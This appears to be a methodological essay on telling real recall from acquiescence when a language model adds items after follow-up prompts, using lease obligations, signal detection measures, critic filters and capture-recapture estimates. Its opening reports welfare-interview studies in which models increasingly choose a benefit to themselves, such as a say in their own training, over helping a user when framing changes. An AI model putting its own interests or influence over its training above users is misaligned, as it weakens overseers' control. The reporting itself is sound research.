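Rewording a question can change a model's answer even when the meaning stays the same. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, gave models a human wellbeing questionnaire on areas such as autonomy and purpose in life to test whether their answers were stable. According to Martorell and Bianchi, the answers changed when the questions were rephrased.

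Newer models seem harder to lead. Eleos conducted 259 interviews with two unfinished versions of Claude Mythos Preview and found it "significantly less suggestible than Opus 4" on these subjects, according to Anthropic's system card for the model (2026). When asked whether it was conscious, the model said it was uncertain, but it usually gave a qualified "yes" if the interviewer pressed for a more definite answer.

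This resembles a follow-up prompt, since a further question drew out a claim absent from the first answer. But the interviewer asked for more certainty, and a firm "no" would also have satisfied that request. The model may have said "yes" out of acquiescence, or it may have leaned that way from the start. Either way, the number of models that claim to be conscious would depend on whether interviewers accept "I don't know".

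Anthropic also measured how framing affects the preferences a model states. It asked models to choose between a change that would benefit them, such as a say in their own training, and a minor act of helpfulness, such as saving a user a few hours. It put the question plainly, then with a statement that it came from Anthropic's model welfare team, and then with a note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. The table shows how often each model chose the benefit to itself:

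| Model | Plain question | From the welfare team | With the note about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59% | 83% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 45% | 57% |

(The card gives the last two figures for Mythos Preview in the opposite order in one passage. The order here matches its main result and the pattern in the other models.)

When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview each question 30 times, varying the wording and the order of the options, only 8% of its answers differed from its usual one. Yet mentioning the welfare team changed the overall result by 24 points. Answers that are consistent under one framing can still change under another, so repeating a question is not enough to show that the answer is reliable.

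Training can also make answers consistent without making them accurate. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's frequent statements of uncertainty about its experiences often traced back to training data about uncertainty over model consciousness. The company considers some hedging appropriate, because the model probably cannot observe itself reliably, but it found the amount excessive.

The same caution applies to the ratings in later cards. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, the model's ratings of its own sentiment in automated interviews are among the highest and most consistent of any model the company has evaluated. The card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports ratings similar to those of other recent models. Martorell and Bianchi report that when Anthropic earlier compared such ratings with emotion probes, it found at most moderate correlations. They add that the company read the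 probes only after asking the question.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5's estimate of the chance that it has moral status fell to between 15% and 35% when Anthropic gave it the draft system card and extensive internal documents. Mowshowitz suspects that the documents anchored the estimate. Any figure in them would have been in the model's context, so the model could have repeated Anthropic's view as its own.

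## Questions and checks that separate recall from acquiescence

If a model adds two obligations after being asked "Did you forget anything?", the additions alone do not show whether it found them in the lease or went along with the question. A fairly small experiment can distinguish these cases for a given model and type of document.

### A test with known answers

The test needs leases for which all the tenant's obligations are known, for example because two lawyers listed them separately and then settled their differences. The experimenter prepares two conversations for each lease. In both, the user asks for the tenant's obligations, and the experimenter writes the reply, which is presented to the model as its own. One reply lists every obligation, and the other omits one at random. The user then asks "Did you forget anything?", and the experimenter records whether the model adds anything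 and whether the addition is correct.

With prepared replies, the same lease appears in both the complete and incomplete groups. Sorting the model's own first answers into these groups would be simpler, but the incomplete ones would come mostly from long or badly drafted leases, where false additions may be more common anyway. The drawback of prepared replies is that the model did not write the list, so a smaller batch with its real first answers is a useful check.

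Someone who does not know which conversation an addition came from should compare it with the lease itself rather than with an answer key, because answer keys contain mistakes. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) built answer keys for 558 short documents with at most six items each. Both authors also counted the items in 40 of the documents without seeing the key. One author's count matched the key on 35 documents, and the other's matched on 38.

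The complete lists are as important as the incomplete ones. Chen and colleagues tested how well models spot missing items, and they included some correct answer keys. Once they subtracted the errors that the models wrongly reported in those keys, the detection rate was too low to distinguish from zero.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory deals with decisions about whether something is present when the evidence is uncertain. It separates how well an observer can tell the two cases apart from how readily the observer says "yes". In the lease test, a hit is an addition to an incomplete list and a false alarm is an addition to a complete one. With *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate, the two measures are

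*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. The sensitivity, *d*′, is zero if the model adds items equally often to both kinds of list. The criterion, *c*, is negative if the model adds items readily and positive if it is reluctant.

Here are three invented models, each tested on 100 incomplete and 100 complete lists:

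| Model | Hits | False alarms | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 84 | 50 | 0.99 | −0.50 |
| Reluctant | 50 | 16 | 0.99 | +0.50 |
| Acquiescent | 84 | 80 | 0.15 | −0.92 |

The eager and acquiescent models behave the same on incomplete lists, but the acquiescent one adds items almost regardless of whether any are missing. The eager and reluctant models are equally good at telling complete lists from incomplete ones (*d*′) and differ only in how much evidence they need before adding an item (*c*). Raising *d*′ would require a better model, while a change of wording may be enough to move *c*.

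Any addition counts as a hit here, so that hits can be compared with false alarms. Some hits will name the wrong item, so the experimenter should report separately how many named the missing obligation.

Plain accuracy hides these differences. *GeoContext* (2026), which tests whether models can tell true location claims from false ones, points out that a model that always answers "no" gets every false claim right even if it cannot judge location. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), two models scored 0.65 and 0.64 on a test of when to use a software tool, but one rarely used the tool even when it should have, while the other used it in most cases, including many where it should not have.

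The criterion also depends on the prompt. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were written by AI and were told what share of the texts were. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share, which left little room for a measurable shift. Across all 72, the criterion *c* changed by 1.19 on average, while sensitivity *d*′ changed by 0.14, with no consistent direction. If "Did you forget anything?" works as a hint that omissions are common, it should likewise produce more additions without making the model better at finding what is missing.

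### What each change of wording isolates

A low criterion can have several causes. The model may be going along with the question, applying a loose definition of an obligation, or reacting to something earlier in the conversation. Changing one thing at a time helps to tell these apart:

| Comparison | What a difference indicates |
|---|---|
| Incomplete and complete lists, same question | The additions depend on a real gap |
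| The question with and without "'Nothing' is a fine answer" | Pressure to supply an item |
| "Did you forget anything?" and "Does anything here not belong?", both on correct lists | Which way the model errs when nothing is wrong |
| The same list in the original conversation and in a new one | An effect of the earlier turns |

The two versions of the question should differ only in whether they permit the model to answer "nothing". If the neutral version also told the model to reread the lease, either instruction could explain a drop in false additions. The comparison should also count the real omissions the model reports, because the permission may make it give up on finding them.

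Barali and Paudel gave eight open models documents with fewer items than the prompt asked for. Showing a minimum number in the answer template, without enforcing it, raised the share of lists that were too long from 34.5% to 55.4%. Adding a line that said fewer items were fine removed the increase on average, but the models then missed more true items. That looks more like a stricter criterion for listing items than better judgement. When software forced the models to reach the minimum, allowing them to write "N/A" reduced the share of padded lists from 90.1% to 51.0%.

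These requests came at the start, not in a follow-up. But Barali and Paudel also had software reject short lists and send the model the error message, and the share of padded lists from Qwen3.5-9B rose from 10.0% to 69.0%. That message is much more forceful than "Did you forget anything?" because it states that the list is too short. A neutral follow-up should also avoid naming a number, because even asking for "up to" a given number raised the share of overlong lists to 42.7%.

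The reversed question tests whether a model reports whichever kind of error the user suggests. Given a complete and correct list, an acquiescent model will add a duty when asked what it forgot and remove one when asked what does not belong. A model that merely has a loose definition of an obligation will add duties but should rarely remove any. The comparison should use only correct lists, because models are much better at spotting extra items than missing ones, so hit rates on flawed lists would differ between the two questions even without acquiescence.

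Reversing a yes/no question can also separate a model's preference for a word from its threshold for acting. Dong, Hu and colleagues asked whether using a tool was "a wise choice" or, in other versions, "a mistake". "No" means "do not act" in the first case and "act" in the second, so a preference for the word "no" makes a model look more cautious on the first question and less cautious on the second by the same amount. The average of the two thresholds gives the real threshold, and half their difference gives the preference. In four of the 16 models tested this way, a preference for "no" accounted for most or all of the apparent caution, while the other 12 remained cautious after correcting for it.

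In the new conversation, the experimenter supplies the same lease and list and asks, "Is anything missing from this list?" Both conversations should use this wording, because "Did you forget anything?" makes no sense in the new one, where the model has not yet written anything. If false additions are rarer in the new conversation, the earlier turns contributed to them, perhaps because the user seemed dissatisfied.

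Another option is to give a new session only the lease and see whether the model lists the late item without any hint. If it does, the follow-up question was not needed to produce the item, but the item could still be false, because a model that associates window insurance with leases may list it every time. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), on finding software flaws with many agents, describes a case in which more than 80 agents endorsed a vulnerability that a single test showed did not exist.

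The test needs a fair number of leases. With 100 conversations per condition, a false-alarm rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Asking about the same ten leases ten times each would give a less reliable result, because the answers for one lease tend to resemble each other.

### Checking items one at a time

A user with a single lease and no answer key can still check each obligation the model reports. The simplest check is to ask the model for a quotation and its location, such as "clause 14.2", for each obligation, and then use software to search the lease for the quotation. If the model invents a duty to repaint every three years and a sentence that imposes it, the search won't find that sentence.

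A quotation check removes false items that the model invented, but not those it took from the document. In *Recall Them All*, Singhania, Razniewski and Weikum had a model list the people connected with particular characters, places or organisations in books. Depending on the method, 38% to 55% of the names it produced did not appear in the book, and a text search would remove all of those. In Barali and Paudel's experiment, about half of the added entries passed a check that they occurred in the document. In one example, the model had to find three requests in an email that contained only one, and it filled the other two places with a remark about the accounting group and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

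The check therefore needs another step, asking whether the quoted passage imposes a duty on the tenant. A quotation requirement can also remove true items. If one clause requires the tenant to maintain "the Premises" and a definition elsewhere includes the garden in the Premises, no single sentence states the duty to maintain the garden. Asking for one or more passages avoids this.

### What filters cost in true items

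In a separate verification pass, a model checks whether the source supports each item, one at a time. But it sometimes accepts false items and rejects true ones, and studies often report the false items removed more prominently than the true ones lost.

In *Reasoning vs. Critic-Based Verification for Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models*, a 2026 workshop paper, Assi, Karabadji and colleagues had models extract relationships between genes, diseases and drugs from 75 research abstracts. They then used a second prompt, called a critic, to check whether the text explicitly supported each relationship, with attention to negation, speculation and direction. The critic rejected, for example, the claim that metformin treats certain patients, because the text said the drug was not recommended for them.

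The paper's headline figure is a 58.5% reduction in false positives, from 1,089 to 452. This applies to Llama-3.2 without an example in the prompt, and its recall rate fell from 9.0% to 6.2%. The published precision and false-positive figures also make it possible to work out roughly how many true relationships each critic removed:

| Model | False items | True items | True items lost |
|---|---|---|---|
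| Llama-3.2, no example | 1,089 → 452 | 57 → 39 | 32% |
| Llama-3.2, one example | 395 → 234 | 59 → 52 | 12% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95 → 7 | 47 → 20 | 57% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, extended thinking | 31 → 11 | 39 → 22 | 44% |

The paper also highlights that Claude's critic raised precision from 33.1% to 74.1%, but the critic discarded more than half of the true relationships. It removed about three false items for each true one it lost, while Llama's critic, with no example, removed about 35. Much of that difference comes from how many false items each list contained. Extended thinking improved Claude's list with a smaller loss of true relationships. Before any critic was applied, it cut the false items from 95 to 31 and the true ones from 47 to 39.

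Some of the "false" items were correct relationships with labels that the answer key did not use. One example in the prompt showed Llama the expected labels and removed more false items than the critic did, without losing any true ones. For a lease, defining what counts as an obligation before the first request may likewise save more work than checking afterwards.

*Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (Dunivin, Noori and colleagues, 2026) tested a critic with a smaller drawback. GPT-4o labelled about 3,000 emails for six themes, such as whether a project's mentors were involved. In the emails, members of the Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source software, assessed projects. A second call reviewed each assigned label, together with the first call's reasons, and could veto the label. The researchers used the critic on the four themes with the most false labels,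 where it raised F1 scores by 0.04 to 0.25.

A human coder had judged 60 assigned labels for each theme. The published rates imply these counts:

| Theme | Invalid labels vetoed | Valid labels vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural alignment | 12 of 16 | 3 of 44 |
| Mentor engagement | 27 of 32 | 7 of 28 |
| Policy compliance | 7 of 12 | 0 of 48 |
| Technical and market | 21 of 28 | 2 of 32 |
| All four | 67 of 88 (76%) | 12 of 152 (8%) |

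Part of the advantage probably comes from the instructions, which described the specific mistakes GPT-4o had made. The researchers also had to repeat a rule that one bad reason does not invalidate a label if another reason holds, because the critic otherwise rejected too many valid labels. They identified the mistakes in the same 240 labels they used for this comparison, so the critic might do somewhat worse on new ones. The critic reviewed only assigned labels, so it could not recover any that the first call had missed.

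A filter like this is most useful after a first stage that deliberately collects too much. Singhania and colleagues built such a system for questions with long answers, such as the 57 friends of Harry Potter. Their software retrieves passages from the books, gives them to Llama 3.1 70B in small batches, and combines the names the model outputs. It then uses the passages that produced the most names to search for similar passages. Using five versions of each search query instead of one raised the average share of true names found from 76.2% to 83.6%, but lowered precision from 20.5% to 13.7%.

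The mildest filter dropped the names with the lowest scores, based on how often and how confidently the model had reported them. It lowered recall by 2.6 points, to 81.0%, and raised precision by 2.3 points, to 16.0%. A stricter filter gave the model supporting passages for each name and asked a yes/no question about whether the claimed relationship was correct. That raised precision to 46.6%, but Singhania and colleagues found that it rejected too many valid names. When at least half the list had to be correct, the score-based filter could retain 48.5% of the true names and the yes/no question 31.7%.

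Collecting many candidates and then filtering them does not guarantee a better list. When Chen and colleagues had models sample candidates and then verify them, the resulting lists were no better than those written in one go.

### Estimating a total from two runs

These filters don't show how many true items are still missing, but capture–recapture, a method from wildlife biology, can give an estimate. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and later see what share of a second catch is marked. If most of the second catch is marked, the first catch must have included most of the population. Software engineers use the same calculation with two people who inspect a program separately. Two runs of a model in new conversations can replace the two inspectors.

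Suppose one run lists 14 obligations, the other lists 15, and 11 appear on both lists:

| | In run 2 | Not in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In run 1 | 11 | 3 |
| Not in run 1 | 4 | unknown |

The first run found 11 of the 15 obligations on the second list, or 73%. If it also found 73% of all the obligations in the lease, there are 14 / 0.73, or about 19. Douglas Chapman's version of the calculation corrects for small samples:

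*N̂* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of shared items. This gives 15 × 16 / 12 − 1 = 19. The two lists contain 18 different obligations between them, so the estimate is that both runs missed one. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses the same formula to estimate how many infections went unreported. In simulated code inspections, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, found Chapman's estimator the most suitable of six for two inspectors.

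A follow-up prompt can't supply the second list because the model can see its first answer and will mostly avoid repeating it, which leaves little or no overlap. If the first answer listed 14 obligations and the follow-up added four new ones, the formula would give 15 × 5 / 1 − 1, or 74 obligations.

Fabricated items distort the estimate even when the runs are separate:

| | *n*₁ | *n*₂ | *m* | Estimate |
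|---|---|---|---|---|
| True items only | 14 | 15 | 11 | 19 |
| Three different fabricated items in each run | 17 | 18 | 11 | 27.5 |
| The same three fabricated items in both runs | 17 | 18 | 14 | 21.8 |
| True items only, but two shared ones not matched | 14 | 15 | 9 | 23 |

Fabrications that differ between the runs inflate the estimate most, because they lengthen both lists without adding to the overlap, which makes each run seem to have missed a lot. The six invented duties raise the estimate by 8.5. The estimate grows by a factor of roughly 1 / (*P*₁ × *P*₂), where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the precision of the two lists. Fabrications that appear in both runs raise the estimate only by about their own number, but they can't be detected from the overlap.

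The last row shows what happens if the user doesn't notice that "keep the drains clear" and "prevent blockages in the pipes" are the same duty. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities*, a study in Cambodia, notes the same risk for children who were counted twice but not recognised as matches. The user can avoid this by checking every item against the lease and matching duplicates before using the formula.

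Hard-to-find items make the estimate too low. Suppose a lease has 20 obligations, of which 15 are plainly worded and five are in an annex. Each run has a 90% chance of finding each plainly worded obligation and a 10% chance of finding each one in the annex. On average, each run lists 14 obligations, and about 12.2 appear in both lists. Chapman's formula then gives a total of about 16, barely above the 15.8 different obligations the two runs find together, so the combined list would look complete with about four obligations missing.

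The error can be larger. In one scenario that El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated, a program had 30 defects, 20 of them very hard to find. Each inspector would find 5.5 on average, with about two in common, so the formula gives roughly 13 defects instead of 30. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report that software inspections do not fully meet the method's assumptions, which leads to underestimates of the remaining faults. The same difficulty arises with diseases. In *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017*, milder and older cases of whooping cough were expected to be less likely to be tested and reported.

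Two runs of one model are especially likely to miss the same items, because they use the same parameters and read the same text. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the estimate is too low when two sources tend to record the same cases, and that checking for this requires at least a third source. That source could be a list from a different developer's model or from a person. If every fabrication has been removed, the estimate from two runs of one model is best treated as a rough minimum.

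With more runs, a user can also forecast how many new items further runs would produce. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) asked models many times for theorems they knew, then used a half, a third or a quarter of the answers to estimate how many new theorems the rest would contain. The estimates closely matched the real numbers for every model. Such a forecast can help a user decide whether further runs are worthwhile, but it can include false items and leaves out anything the model would never mention.

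### What a survey or audit should report

Because the count grows with each further pass, a total such as "22 obligations" is hard to interpret on its own. A survey or audit that relies on a model's counts should report:

- the count in the first answer
- the number of items each follow-up prompt added
- the exact wording of every prompt, with the model's version and whether each question came in the same conversation or a new one
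- the rule for when to stop asking, and whether the researchers set it in advance
- the precision of a checked sample, with separate figures for the first answers and the additions

For one lease, this could read: "The first answer listed 15 obligations. We then asked 'Did you forget anything?' twice, as we had decided beforehand, and the answers added four obligations and then three." A reader can then compare the result with one from a survey that asked only once.

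The stopping rule matters especially when a survey compares groups. If the researchers ask until the model has nothing to add, a model that acquiesces more readily will produce longer lists from the same leases. If they repeat the question just for counts that look low, they will raise only those counts, which shrinks any real difference between the groups. Asking every time, or a fixed number of times, avoids the second problem.

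The checked sample can be used to estimate how many of the listed items are true. Suppose a model auditing 1,000 leases lists 15,000 obligations in its first answers and 7,000 more after follow-up prompts. A lawyer checks 50 randomly chosen items from each group and confirms 46 from the first and 20 from the second. The estimate is then 15,000 × 0.92 + 7,000 × 0.40 = 16,600 true obligations, compared with the 22,000 reported.

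A sample of 50 is enough to show that the additions are much less reliable than the first answers, but too small to measure their precision closely. With 20 of 50 confirmed, the true precision is plausibly between 28% and 54%, so the 7,000 additions may contain between about 1,900 and 3,800 real obligations. The sample also can't be used to estimate how many obligations are missing from the lists. For that, the lawyer would have to read a few of the leases in full.
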